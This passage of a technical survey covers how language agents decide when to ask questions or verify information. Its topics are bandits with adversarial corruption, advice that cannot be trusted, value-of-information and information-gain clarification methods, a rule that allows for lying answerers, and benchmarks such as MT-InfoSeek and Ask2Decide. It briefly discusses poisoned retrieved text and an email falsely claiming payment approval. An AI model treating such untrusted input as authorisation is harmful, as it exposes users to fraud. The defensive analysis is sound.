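If an adversary makes A look wrong in every early trial, B seems better by 0.7, and the agent drops A after only 76 trials of each. The adversary alters about 68 results, and the agent then makes almost 2,000 avoidable mistakes. As with the single lie in a binary search, a little corruption does lasting damage because the agent never revisits its conclusion.

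*Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* (Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme, 2018) introduced a model of this problem, with click fraud and fake reviews as examples. The total corruption, C, is the largest change the adversary makes to any arm's result in each round, added up over all rounds. The adversary knows how likely the agent is to pick each arm, but not which one it will pick in a given round.

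Their solution runs several copies of the elimination method side by side. The fast copies get most of the rounds and learn quickly. The slow copies get few rounds, chosen at random, so they receive only a small share of the corruption. If a slow copy eliminates an arm, the faster copies must drop it too. The agent doesn't need to know C. Apart from logarithmic factors, the regret for two arms is at most about (KC + 1)/Δ, where Δ is the gap between the arms. Lykouris and colleagues also prove that some growth in regret in proportion to C is unavoidable for any method that is nearly optimal on honest results.

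Gupta, Koren and Talwar (2019), in *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, reduced the regret to about KC + 1/Δ by never dropping an arm for good. Their method works in periods of increasing length. In each period, it tries each arm about 1/g² times, where g is how much worse than the best arm it looked in the previous period. It ignores results from before that, so old lies stop mattering. With C = 68, K = 2 and Δ = 0.2, the earlier formula gives 685 and this one gives 141.

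Those figures leave out large constants. With the constants in Gupta and colleagues' proof and a 5% chance of failure, the first period alone would last about 17,000 rounds. The agent would choose at random throughout that period, so an agent with 10,000 invoices would get no benefit. The theorem is good evidence that an agent should keep retesting the options it has rejected, but an agent with so few invoices would need smaller constants, which the proof doesn't cover.

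According to *Robust and Computationally Efficient Linear Contextual Bandits under Adversarial Corruption* (2026), the standard benchmark is now to add a term for C rather than multiply by it. Researchers have extended this benchmark to linear bandits, in which d features describe each option and the expected payoff is a weighted sum of those features.

A stronger adversary sees the agent's choice before altering the result. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* (Di and Gu, 2026) explains why this is harmful to one family of methods. If an agent picks an option only 1% of the time, these methods multiply each result from it by 100 to make up for the rounds in which it wasn't picked. An adversary who waits until the agent picks that option has his false results multiplied by 100 too. Di and Gu's algorithm keeps regret to about √(dT log K) +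 dC, even if the adversary also chooses the true payoffs. Apart from logarithmic factors, this matches the best known result without corruption, and no method can improve on the dC term.

That algorithm needs to know C. *A Jointly Efficient and Near-Optimal Algorithm for Heteroskedastic Generalized Linear Bandits* (2026) explains that an agent that doesn't know C can't in general do as well against an adversary who sees its choice. If the agent's regret on honest results is about d√T, corruption of only about √T (100 over 10,000 rounds) can make its regret grow in proportion to T. Using an upper limit on C is safe but gives a weaker guarantee, much as planning for extra lies requires extra questions. If the agent can keep its choices hidden until the results are in, it can use methods that don't need a limit on C.

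### Limiting the damage from advice

An agent with no record of its adviser and no probability that the advice is honest can still choose how much to lose if the advice is bad. *Online Computation with Untrusted Advice* (Angelopoulos, Dürr and colleagues, 2019) evaluates a decision rule by two worst-case ratios, one for when the advice is right and one for when an adversary chooses it. Each ratio compares the agent's loss with what it would have lost if it had known the future.

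The simplest example is the choice between renting and buying. Suppose the agent can rent a verification tool for 1 a day or buy it for B = 10, and doesn't know how many days it will need the tool. Without advice, it can rent for nine days and buy on the tenth. The most it can pay is then 19, when buying on the first day would have cost 10. That is a ratio of 1.9, and no fixed rule can guarantee a lower one.

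Now an adviser predicts whether the agent will need the tool for at least ten days. If the agent followed this blindly, it might rent for years on a false "no", and the ratio would have no limit. Angelopoulos and colleagues give a safer rule with an adjustable number k between 1 and B:

1. If the adviser says "no", rent for nine days and buy on the tenth, as without advice.
2. If the adviser says "yes", rent until day k and buy then.

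If "yes" is true, the agent pays k − 1 in rent and then 10 to buy. Buying at once would have cost only 10, so the ratio is 1 + (k − 1)/10. If "yes" is false, the worst case is that the agent's need ends on the day it buys. It has then paid k − 1 + 10, while renting for all k days would have cost k, so the ratio is 1 + 9/k. A true "no" adds no cost, and a false "no" gives the usual ratio of 1.9.

| Day of purchase after "yes" (k) | Worst ratio if the advice is right | Worst ratio if the advice is malicious |
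|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 10 |
| 2 | 1.1 | 5.5 |
| 5 | 1.4 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 1.9 | 1.9 |

No fixed rule can beat this trade-off, even with more detailed advice. To keep the ratio at 1 + (k − 1)/10 when the advice is right and the need is long, the agent has to buy by day k. An adversary can give the same advice when the need will end on the day of purchase, and the agent will still buy that day because it can't tell the two cases apart. A rule that randomizes some of its choices can do better on both measures, because the adversary then doesn't know exactly when the agent will buy.

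Accepting slightly worse performance under good advice can greatly reduce the harm from malicious advice. Moving the purchase from day 1 to day 2 raises the ratio under good advice by 0.1 and cuts the ratio under malicious advice almost in half. The tradeoff is less favorable in bin packing, the problem of fitting items into as few containers as possible. One of Angelopoulos and colleagues' bin packing algorithms guarantees ratios of 1.5 with good advice and 6 with malicious advice, and accepting 1.55 with good advice lowers the ratio with malicious advice to 5.1.

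The agent can choose k by weighting the two ratios if it has even a rough idea of the adviser's honesty. With weights of 80% for good advice and 20% for malicious advice, the average ratio for the rented tool is lowest at k = 5, where it is 1.68, compared with 2.8 for buying at once and 1.9 for buying on the tenth day. Each average combines two worst cases, so the agent will usually pay less than these ratios imply.

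## Building the choice to ask or act into a language agent

A language agent has to estimate payoffs and probabilities for itself. When someone types "book me a flight to London", the agent must work out what the request could mean, how likely each meaning is, and whether a question is worth the person's time. Several recent methods do this. They get many of their numbers from a language model and assume that whoever answers tells the truth.

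### Estimating what a question is worth

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply the standard formula to language agents. Their method needs no extra training. Before each possible question, the agent goes through these steps:

1. It lists the possible intents, meaning the things the user might want or the conditions a patient might have. The language model gives each one a probability.
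2. It works out the expected payoff of every available action and notes the best.
3. The model proposes a few questions with a fixed set of answers, such as yes or no.
4. For each question, the model predicts how a user with each intent would answer. Weighting these predictions by the probabilities of the intents gives the chance of each answer.
5. The agent adds each possible answer to the conversation as if the user had given it. The model then estimates the probabilities of the intents again, and the agent finds the best action under the new estimates.
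6. The agent averages the resulting payoffs over the possible answers, then subtracts the payoff from step 2 and the cost of asking. If the best question has a positive net value, the agent asks it and starts again with the real answer. Otherwise it acts.

Suppose the agent is 60% sure of a diagnosis and a correct diagnosis earns 10, so acting now is worth 6. A yes-or-no question would raise its confidence to 90% after a "yes". After a "no", its confidence would fall to 30%, and a different diagnosis would be the most likely, at 50%. If both answers are equally likely, deciding after hearing the answer is worth 10 × (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 7, so the question is worth 1. If a correct diagnosis earned only 1, the same question would be worth 0.1.

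Step 5 departs from the theory because the model makes a fresh estimate instead of applying Bayes' rule, so its new probabilities may not average to the old ones. If the model stayed 70% sure of the first diagnosis after "no", the agent would value the question at 2 instead of 1. The extra value would come from an expected rise in confidence that Bayes' rule doesn't allow.

### What the experiments found

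Dong and colleagues tested the method on four tasks, using GPT-4.1 from OpenAI and Gemini 2.5 Flash from Google:

- In an animal guessing game, the agent had to identify one of 100 animals, for a reward of 1.
- In a diagnosis task based on real conversations between doctors and patients, it had to identify one of 15 diseases, for a reward of 10.
- In a flight task, it saw a user's choices over five rounds and had to predict which of three new flights the user would prefer.
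- In a simulated online shop, it had to buy the right product after the experimenters had removed details such as size and colour from the request.

The experimenters compared the method with four alternatives: never asking, asking a fixed number of questions, telling the model to ask whenever it was unsure, and asking until the model's stated confidence passed a threshold. They tried several values for the fixed number and the threshold, and compared the new method with the best ones.

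The table shows the average payoff after subtracting the cost of the questions. The scores for animals and diagnosis are larger because each is the total for ten animal games and one diagnosis.

| Task and model | Cost per question | Value-of-information method | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals and diagnosis, GPT-4.1 | 0.01 | 14.14 | 14.40 (fixed number of questions) |
| Animals and diagnosis, GPT-4.1 | 0.05 | 9.07 | 8.30 (fixed number) |
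| Animals and diagnosis, Gemini | 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 (fixed number) |
| Animals and diagnosis, Gemini | 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 (50% confidence threshold) |
| Animals and diagnosis, Gemini | 0.20 | −0.96 | 0 (no questions) |
| Flights, GPT-4.1 | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.32 (fixed number) |
| Flights, GPT-4.1 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.22 (fixed number) |
| Shopping, GPT-4.1 | 0.01 | 0.60 | 0.60 (90% confidence threshold) |
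| Shopping, GPT-4.1 | 0.05 | 0.52 | 0.54 (no questions) |

Dong and colleagues report that their method matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions, by as much as 1.36 points. Their tables show it falling short in five conditions, but three of the gaps are small, so the count presumably treats those as ties. The 1.36-point gain comes from the Gemini row with a cost of 0.05, but another table gives 4.05 against 3.79 for the same model, task and cost, an advantage of only 0.26.

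At a cost of 0.20, the agent did worse than one that never asks. An agent with correct probabilities would ask only when it expected to gain, so on average it should do at least as well as one that never asks. This suggests that the model overestimated what its questions would achieve. Still, the method came close to the best alternative in most settings without tuning.

### Asking until the agent is confident

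A confidence threshold is simpler because the agent needs only one number from the model, but the right threshold depends on the task and the penalty for asking. In the Gemini experiments on animals and diagnosis, the best threshold was 90% when the penalty per question was 0.01 and 50% when it was 0.10.

A confidence threshold also doesn't account for the stakes. If the accounts agent is 90% sure that an invoice is genuine, a perfect answer is worth 3, but for an invoice a hundredth of the size it is worth 0.03. An agent that asks whenever its confidence is below 95% would ask about both. It would also ask a source that is wrong 40% of the time, even though that source's answer can't change the decision.

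In one animal game from Dong and colleagues' tests, the threshold agent kept asking until question 17, although it had reached the right animal by question 8, when their method would have stopped. In a diagnosis test, the threshold agent stopped after nine questions with 90% confidence in a wrong answer. Their agent asked four more questions and changed its diagnosis.

*Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) surveys agents that decide for themselves when to step in. It notes that a fixed threshold on the probability that someone needs help isn't guaranteed to be the best rule, because the value of stepping in also depends on the quality of the help and the risk of getting it wrong.

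### Asking the question that splits the possibilities

The methods based on information gain choose the question that should remove the most uncertainty. Kobalczyk, Astorga and colleagues (2025), in *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs*, use this to find out what a user wants from an ambiguous request:

1. The model writes out a sample of possible solutions, such as 20 animals that fit everything the user has said.
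2. It proposes five questions and answers each one for every solution in the sample.
3. The agent picks the question whose answers divide the sample most evenly.

A question that splits 20 animals into two groups of ten yields 1 bit of information, while one that separates a single animal from the other 19 yields only about 0.29 bits.

Kobalczyk and colleagues found that this worked better than having the model write a question or choose among its own suggestions. They also tried the method on 48 programming tasks in which each question was a test for the finished code. The agent could run its candidate programs on each test to see their results, which removed most of the errors from step 2. The advantage was smaller for the more capable of the two OpenAI models they tested, so it may be smaller still for current models.

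Step 1 assumes that every solution in the sample is equally likely. In the animal game, this simple assumption worked better than using the model's own probabilities. That result is a reason for caution about Dong and colleagues' method, which relies on such probabilities throughout, although it gets them in a different way.

The method doesn't determine when the agent should stop asking. Its formula subtracts a penalty from each question's information gain, but the experiments used the same penalty for every question, so it never affected which one the agent chose. The agent asked a fixed number of questions, and Kobalczyk and colleagues leave the stopping rule to future work. The formula also omits payoffs, so the agent can't tell a harmless ambiguity from a dangerous one.

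### Training an agent to ask

Another option is to train a model to ask good questions without first simulating every answer, so that the agent needs less compute to run.

Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, train a small separate model, called a clarifier, to ask questions on an agent's behalf. During training, a simulated user answers each question, and the reward is how much the exchange raises the log probability that the clarifier assigns to the user's true goal. Asking nothing earns zero, so a question that only adds clutter earns less than not asking.

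They tested the clarifier on simulated customer-service tasks for a shop and an airline. It raised the average share of tasks completed across five agents from 23.6% to 27.3%, asking 1.2 questions per task. An untrained model more than four times its size asked more often and slightly lowered the average share completed.

Deng and colleagues used a strict simulated user that revealed only what the clarifier had specifically asked about. If it had revealed the goal in reply to vague questions, the clarifier could have earned its reward without learning to ask specific ones. Training also requires tasks for which the experimenters know the true goal.

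Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, describe a method called CIGAsk, which trains one model both to ask and to answer. In one of their examples, a user asks for "the operating loss carryforward amount", and the financial table has figures for both 2018 and 2019. Besides a reward for the final answer, the model gets two others:

- For each question, it earns more if the user's reply makes the correct final answer more probable. A frozen copy of the model measures this by comparing the conversation with and without the reply.
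- At the end, it gains 0.3 if the request was ambiguous and it asked. It loses 0.3 if it failed to ask about an ambiguous request or asked about a clear one. Answering a clear request directly earns no bonus.

The frozen copy matters because a model that scores its own questions changes the scoring as it learns. When Li and colleagues let the model score its own questions, its answer quality fell from 0.795 to 0.607, on a scale where 1 means the wording matches the correct answer.

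On questions about financial tables, the trained model asked for clarification on 87% of the ambiguous requests and 26% of the clear ones. A version that relied on prompting alone asked on 33% of the ambiguous requests and 41% of the clear ones, so it asked more often when it didn't need to. Without the second reward, the trained model asked on only 17% of the ambiguous requests.

CIGAsk needs examples that someone has labelled as ambiguous or clear, and its bonus of 0.3 is the same for a trivial mistake and a serious one. CIGAsk also depends on the simulated user. When Li and colleagues replaced that user with a much weaker model, the trained agent asked about only 46% of the ambiguous requests. Only one of the eight replies they checked from the weaker model matched what the user was supposed to want.

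Asking an unreliable source less often makes sense, but the agent learned to ask less often in general. To treat a trusted colleague differently from a stranger, it needs training that includes different kinds of sources and some way to tell them apart.

| Method | What it needs | When it stops asking | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of information (Dong and colleagues) | Payoffs, a cost per question, a list of intents and their probabilities | No question has a positive net value | Overvalues or undervalues questions when the probabilities are wrong |
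| Confidence threshold | A confidence figure and a threshold tuned to the task | Confidence passes the threshold | Ignores the stakes and the quality of the source |
| Information gain (Kobalczyk and colleagues) | A varied sample of solutions and accurate predicted answers | After a fixed number of questions | Spends questions on differences that don't matter |
| Trained clarifier (Deng and colleagues) | Training tasks with known goals and a strict simulated user | Learned in training | Picks up bad habits from a badly designed simulated user |
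| CIGAsk (Li and colleagues) | Correct answers, ambiguity labels and an accurate simulated user | Learned in training | Asks about some clear requests and ignores the stakes |

### Bad probabilities and missing possibilities

An overconfident model makes an agent ask too rarely. Suppose the model assigns a 95% probability to an invoice being genuine when the right figure is 70%. At 95%, a perfect answer appears to be worth only 30 × 0.05 = 1.5. If the answer costs 2, the agent pays the invoice without asking and loses 2 on average. Asking would have earned an average of 5 after the cost of the answer.

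Dong and colleagues checked how often the models' top guesses were right at each level of confidence. Confidence matched accuracy reasonably well for animals but less well for diagnosis, the task with the higher stakes.

A possibility the agent has left out is harder to notice. Suppose the agent considers only whether an invoice is genuine or fraudulent, but the invoice is a second copy of one it has already paid. It asks the supplier, who truthfully says that the invoice is genuine, and the agent pays twice. Asking about duplicates could not have seemed worthwhile, because the agent's calculation didn't include that possibility.

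Kobalczyk and colleagues reduce this risk by drawing a new sample of solutions before every question, so a possibility missing from one sample can turn up in the next. They also found that asking the model for a "diverse and representative" set improved coverage, especially in small samples. An agent with a fixed list can keep some probability for "none of these", but yes-or-no questions about the listed options won't reveal what is missing.

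### Planning against someone who picks the hardest case

All of these methods do well on average over the expected cases. In *Game of Thought*, Cui, Ling and Ng (2026) plan for the worst case instead. They treat the search for information as a game in which an adversary chooses the hidden item and the agent tries to identify it in as few questions as possible.

In their smallest example, the item is "Oppenheimer", the mathematician Alan Turing or the film *A Beautiful Mind*. "Oppenheimer" counts as both a person and a film. The agent has three questions, and the answer to each is "no" for exactly one item:

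| Question | Oppenheimer | Alan Turing | *A Beautiful Mind* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it related to codes? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Is it a film? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Is it a person? | Yes | Yes | No |

Suppose the agent always starts by asking about codes. An adversary who knows this picks Turing or *A Beautiful Mind*. The answer is then "yes", which leaves two items, so the agent always needs a second question.

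If the agent picks its first question at random, the adversary can't prepare for it. Whichever item he chose, there is a one in three chance that the question singles it out. The expected number of questions is

1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 2 = 5/3

The agent can't do better than this against a clever adversary. If the adversary also picks his item at random, any first question has only a one-in-three chance of settling the matter.

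The best probabilities change if some items are more urgent than others. Suppose each question carries a penalty of 3 when the item is Oppenheimer and 2 when it is either of the others. The agent should then start with the codes question three quarters of the time and each of the others one eighth of the time. The expected total penalty is 3.75 whichever item the adversary picks. If the agent were equally likely to start with each question, the adversary could raise the expected total to 5 by picking Oppenheimer.

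Larger games have too many possible conversations to solve completely, so Cui and colleagues look only three questions ahead, with the language model proposing three questions at each point. They estimate how many more questions the agent would need after that, solve this smaller game, and draw the next question at random from the solution. They repeat this after each answer.

They compared this with an earlier method that assumes every item is equally likely and maximises information gain. In the hardest case among 100 diseases, the new method needed 12.2 questions with GPT-4.1, while the earlier method needed 13 and the model needed 16.8 when it chose its own questions. For 59 car faults, the figures were 7.9, 9 and 12.7. In tests with another model, planning for the worst case made little difference to the average number of questions for the diseases.

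This adversary picks the item but must then answer every question truthfully. Cui and colleagues state this as an assumption, and their method depends on it because the method permanently rules out every item that contradicts an answer. When they tried to reproduce the earlier method with a separate model giving the answers, that model's mistakes often eliminated the right item and forced the game to restart. For their own tests, they used the answers the questioner had already predicted, so the questioner and answerer always agreed.

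The three questions in the small example are the only useful ways to divide three items. If the adversary could also lie once, the agent would be playing the Rényi–Ulam game and could need five questions to identify one of three items.

An "adversarial" answerer in *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) has a similar limit. It chooses replies that delay the agent as long as possible, but they are always consistent with the truth.

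### Where these methods assume honesty

Dong and colleagues' method assumes truthful answers at step 4, where it estimates the probability of each answer given each intent. For the animal game, the prompt tells the model to say whether "yes" or "no" is the correct answer for each animal, and the agent uses the result as its prediction of what the source will say. In Kobalczyk and colleagues' method, every later solution has to be consistent with each answer, so one false answer can permanently exclude the right solution. Kobalczyk and colleagues mention that people sometimes answer incorrectly, but they treat this as random noise and leave it out of the model. The two training methods make the same assumption by using simulated users who know the true goal and try to answer accurately.

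Assuming that the answer is true is reasonable when an agent asks its own user which flight they prefer. The assumption becomes risky when the agent uses the same method to get information from a supplier, a web page or another agent.

### Changing the rule to allow for lies

To allow for lies, the agent can replace the honest prediction with a mixture. Let q be the probability that the source is adversarial. Let h(r | s) be the chance that an honest source gives reply r in state s, and let a(r | s) be the same for an adversary. Then

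p(r | s) = (1 − q) h(r | s) + q a(r | s)

The language model can still supply h. It can't supply a simply by predicting what a liar would say, because the most damaging reply depends on what the agent plans to do with it. The agent therefore has to consider whole plans. A plan d specifies an action d(r) for every reply r. In each state, the adversary gives the reply that leads to the lowest payoff under that plan, so the plan's worst expected payoff is

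W(d) = (1 − q) Σₛ p(s) Σᵣ h(r | s) u(d(r), s) + q Σₛ p(s) minᵣ u(d(r), s)

The first part is what the plan earns from an honest source, and the second is what it earns from an adversary. If asking costs c, the net value of the question is

maxd W(d) − maxₐ Σₛ p(s) u(a, s) − c

When q = 0, this is the ordinary rule. The value before subtracting the cost can't be negative, because the agent can always plan to take the same action after every reply. In some problems the agent can do better by randomizing its actions, and W(d) then uses the expected payoff after each reply.

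Suppose the accounts agent is considering emailing a supplier's contact to ask, "Did you send this invoice?" As before, the invoice is genuine with probability 0.7, and paying it earns 10 if genuine and loses 30 if fraudulent. The language model predicts how an honest contact would reply. The last column shows how much paying after each reply would add to the agent's expected payoff if the contact were certainly honest.

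| Reply | Chance if genuine | Chance if fraudulent | Contribution from paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | 0.80 | 0.05 | 5.60 − 0.45 = 5.15 |
| "Not sure" | 0.15 | 0.15 | 1.05 − 1.35 = −0.30 |
| "No" | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.35 − 7.20 = −6.85 |

The ordinary rule would have the agent pay only after "yes", which makes the question worth 5.15.

Now suppose there is a 20% chance that a fraudster controls the email account. Under the same plan, he would reply "no" about a genuine invoice, so that the agent earns nothing, and "yes" about a fraudulent one, so that it loses 30. His part of the calculation comes to 0.7 × 0 − 0.3 × 30 = −9. The question is therefore worth

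0.8 × 5.15 − 0.2 × 9 = 2.32

This is still the best of the eight possible plans. Paying after "not sure" as well would reduce the value to 2.08, and choosing at random doesn't help.

If waiting for the reply costs 3, the net value of asking is 2.15 under the ordinary rule, so the agent sends the email. Under the corrected rule, the net value is −0.68, so the agent holds the invoice without asking. If waiting costs nothing, the corrected value is 5.15 − 14.15q, which reaches zero when q is about 36%.

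The agent should allow for lies when it interprets the answer, as well as when it chooses the question. Dong and colleagues' agent adds the answer it receives to the conversation and has the model estimate the probabilities again. A model that believes the contact would become about 97% sure that the invoice is genuine after a "yes". If there is a 20% chance that the contact is a fraudster who always lies, the correct figure is 86%. The agent should therefore use the mixture in Bayes' rule, or follow the plan it chose before asking.

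A second "yes" from the same account wouldn't help, because, as with repeated phone calls, the same person would be answering.

The agent needs to estimate q from something other than the source, such as past checks or the security of the channel. It should also not gain new permissions from a reply. Tang and colleagues recommend storing permissions separately from the agent's beliefs, so that only a verified approval can change them. An email that says "the director has approved this payment" would then count as evidence but not authorise the payment.

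### Has anyone built this?

A limited search of papers from June 2025 onwards found no language agent that chooses its questions using a mixture of honest and adversarial answers, though one may exist. Guo, Norman and Gerding's method for buying advice comes close, since it estimates each adviser's reliability and subtracts the price. However, they tested it in simulations without language models, and it doesn't plan for advisers who choose when to lie.

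*Optimizing Agentic Reasoning with Retrieval via Synthetic Semantic Information Gain Reward* (2026) notes that a search expected to reduce uncertainty can increase it if the retrieved text is misleading or someone has "poisoned" it. But a rise in uncertainty is an unreliable sign of deception, because a lie can also reduce uncertainty. Suppose the accounts agent believes a source is wrong 10% of the time. If the source falsely calls a fraudulent invoice genuine, the agent's uncertainty falls from 0.88 bits to 0.27, so the lie would count as a very informative answer.

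## Testing whether language agents ask and check when it pays

An agent's asking is calibrated if it asks the best available question whenever that question has positive net value, and otherwise continues with the task. The same standard applies to checking. We can't tell from the final answer alone whether an agent meets this standard, because it can be right after skipping a question it needed or asking one it didn't.

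### What to measure

Suppose the accounts agent can phone a source with a 10% error rate, which makes the call worth 5.4. If the call costs 1, an agent that skips it gives up 4.4 on average. If the call costs 6, an agent that makes it gives up 0.6. These amounts are the agent's regret, meaning how much worse its choice is, on average, than the best choice available at the time. Regret doesn't depend on luck, so an agent that skips the call when it costs 1 still has a regret of 4.4, even if it holds an invoice that turns out to be fraudulent and so does no harm.

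Experimenters can calculate regret only if they know all the probabilities and payoffs. Otherwise they can use simpler measures:

- Missed questions: how often the agent acts without asking for something it needed.
- Needless questions: how often it asks for something that can't improve its decision by more than the cost of asking.
- Sufficiency: whether the facts it had gathered when it acted were enough to settle the matter.

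Final accuracy can hide failures on all of these. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* gives an example from MediQ, a benchmark in which a model is supposed to interview a patient. A 30-billion-parameter model got roughly 60–70% of the cases right from the opening information, without asking anything. Counting questions is no better, because a question about the invoice's department counts the same as one about fraud.

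### Judging how much is missing

*Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* introduces MT-InfoSeek, a benchmark that measures sufficiency directly. It has 5,251 problems in mathematics, logic, biology, medicine and general knowledge, each missing some facts. For most of them, the experimenters know k, the smallest number of facts that would settle the answer whatever it turned out to be. Suppose a model knows only that an animal can swim, which leaves a shark, a dolphin, a penguin and a turtle. Asking whether the animal has gills, lays eggs and has feathers will always identify it, so k is 3, though the question about gills is enough if the animal is a shark. The benchmark includes versions of the same problem with different hidden answers, so a model can't do well by guessing the most likely answer.

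In the logic problems, the models almost always noticed that something was missing, but they were poor at judging how much. When two facts were missing, they underestimated the number more than four times as often as they overestimated it. No model identified exactly the right facts in more than 40% of the problems with two missing, or 20% of those with three, and telling the models how many to look for helped only modestly. They answered correctly when the experimenters supplied all the missing facts, so their errors came from what they asked.

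Models often stopped before they had enough information. A bad first question did little damage if the second asked for a needed fact. In that case, 12 of 14 models got enough information about as often as when their first question did so, to within five percentage points. Persistence mattered more as problems got harder. Across models, the correlation between the number of turns and getting enough information rose from 0.19 with one missing fact to 0.66 with three. This correlation doesn't prove that making a model ask more questions would help. In the school mathematics problems, models that could ask only one question at a time often stopped too early and guessed.

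The medical problems follow published diagnostic pathways, in which, for example, whether pelvic pain is acute or chronic determines which examination comes next. Models that asked questions in the wrong order gave worse final answers, even when they eventually obtained every fact. Models also differed in how well they used information. When the experimenters gave several models the same finished game of Twenty Questions, the stronger ones named the hidden item more often.

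Even MT-InfoSeek's "adversarial" answerer never lies, so the benchmark doesn't test how models handle false answers. Every question also carries the same penalty or none, so the benchmark can show that a model stopped too early to be certain, but not whether reaching certainty was worthwhile.

### Which facts change the plan

Many missing facts make no difference to what an agent should do. Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *From Questions to Decisions*, measure how much each one matters. Their benchmark, Ask2Decide, has 43 planning tasks, such as routing vehicles and assigning nurses. The agent receives a request and a set of records, while an operator knows facts about today that are in neither. The agent can question the operator and run an optimisation solver before it submits a plan.

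A plan's loss is the fraction by which it falls short of the best possible plan, capped at 1. A plan that can't be carried out also has a loss of 1. To value a missing fact, the solver compares the problem with and without it and finds the plan whose larger loss across the two versions is smallest. That loss is the value of the fact. If the same plan is best in both versions, the value is 0.

In a task about blending sweets, asking about a price is useful only if the answer could change the best blend, however much it affects profit. The true price of glucose syrup cuts the best achievable profit from $3,250 to $2,800 but leaves the best blend the same, so an agent that knows everything else gains nothing by asking about it. The true price of maltose does change the best blend, and not knowing it can reduce profit by about 9%.

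The value of a fact also depends on what else the agent knows. In a task about shared rides, one vehicle has to be back by 10:00 instead of 11:40. Knowing this is worth 0.353 to an agent that has only the records, but 0.007 to one that knows all the other hidden facts. Knowing about a 25-minute limit on rides is worth nothing by itself, but 0.141 once the agent knows the rest, much like the two account numbers that were useful only together.

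The measure doesn't account for how likely a fact is. Applied to the invoice's raw payoffs, the same worst-case method would give a perfect answer a value of 10 whatever the prior, because the safest choice is to hold and the worst outcome of holding is losing a genuine payment of 10. The expected value of that answer is 7 when the agent is 70% sure the invoice is genuine and 0.3 when it is 99% sure. An agent with good reason to think a fact is unlikely could sensibly choose not to ask about it, but Ask2Decide would count that as a miss.

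Each task also includes decoys, such as a new return time for the other vehicle, which sound just as important but don't change the best plan. An agent that thinks about its plan should learn the relevant facts more often than the decoys.

| Model | Questions per task | Relevant facts learned | Decoys learned | Loss of first plan | Loss of first plan if told everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
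| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.2 | 52% | 41% | 0.60 | 0.03 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.9 | 39% | 32% | 0.80 | 0.06 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9 | 43% | 38% | 0.82 | 0.26 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.6 | 3% | 0% | 0.98 | 0.17 |

The last two columns separate asking from planning. GPT-6.1 Sol plans almost perfectly when it has every fact, but when it has to ask, its first plan is unworkable on 58% of tasks. It was only slightly more likely to ask about relevant facts than about decoys, and with 43 tasks even that difference is uncertain. Asking more questions didn't solve the problem. On 17 large tasks, it asked 11.2 questions on average and learned 37% of the relevant facts and 39% of the decoys.

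Tang and colleagues score the first plan because the agent learns from a rejection that something is wrong. GLM-5.3 Flash asked almost nothing, yet its loss fell from 0.98 to 0.62 after it revised its rejected plans. How much an agent learns from a rejection depends on the person giving it. In 79 sessions, human operators left out the fact that would have corrected a wrong plan in 43% of their replies to such plans. An ordinary simulated operator left it out only 7% of the time, so the experimenters built one that behaved more like the people.

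The operators could answer only questions about specific objects. Without that rule, an agent could have learned every fact at once by asking, "Is there anything else I should know?" That is often a good question to ask a real colleague, so the results probably understate how well an agent could do with a cooperative person.

### When in a task to ask

A question usually loses value as the agent commits itself. Asking which bank account a supplier uses is worth up to 7 before the agent pays an invoice and little afterwards. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, measured this decline in 84 tasks with incomplete instructions. They supplied the missing information after a set percentage of the number of actions the model normally took with complete instructions. The table shows the share of cases in which the model succeeded at least once in three attempts.

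| What was missing | Never supplied | Supplied at 10% | At 50% | At 90% | Known from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, in tasks using software tools | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.80 |
| Data source, in tasks using software tools | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| Goal, in repairing code | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| Data source, in repairing code | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.83 |

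In the tasks using software tools, learning the goal early helped almost as much as knowing it from the start, but most of that benefit was gone by 30% of the way through, when the success rate was 0.50. A missing data source mattered less at first, partly because agents could find the right table by looking around. In one task, the models that didn't know the user wanted a CSV file (a plain table) produced a different format, and by the halfway point two of three had to discard several steps.

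According to the paper's abstract, clarification after the midpoint is worse than none at all. In the code repairs, however, even information supplied at the 90% point raised success well above the level without it. On a third group of tasks, set in a simulated company, knowing the goal made no clear difference at any point, but the models rarely succeeded there even with full instructions. Each row of the table covers only 18 to 28 combinations of task and model, so the exact shape of the decline is uncertain, but there is still a good case for settling the goal before starting work.

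The experimenters also let three models decide when to ask, in 300 sessions on the company tasks. The prompt warned them that information might be missing. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, on average 43% of the way through, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, about halfway through. Gemini 3 Flash never asked. All of these tasks had something missing, so 52% may well be too low, although Gulati and colleagues call GPT-5.2 an over-clarifier. GPT-5.2 asked more often than Claude Sonnet 4.5 but completed fewer of its sessions (3% compared with 11%), which is another reason not to judge agents by how often they ask. These models are about a year old, and newer ones may ask at different times.

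### Needless questions and missing ones

Zhao, Fang and Cheng (2026), in *When and What to Ask*, use a benchmark called AskBench to score both kinds of error. For its main test, they took 400 questions from mathematics, medicine, science and general reasoning, removed details that the answer depends on, and listed what they removed. A language model plays the user and reveals only what the tested model asks for.

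| Model | Correct answers | Obtained every missing detail before answering | Asked again after obtaining everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56.7% | 12.4% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.5% | 11.8% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 33.2% | 21.4% | 0.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B trained to ask for missing details | 61.5% | 67.9% | 3.0% |
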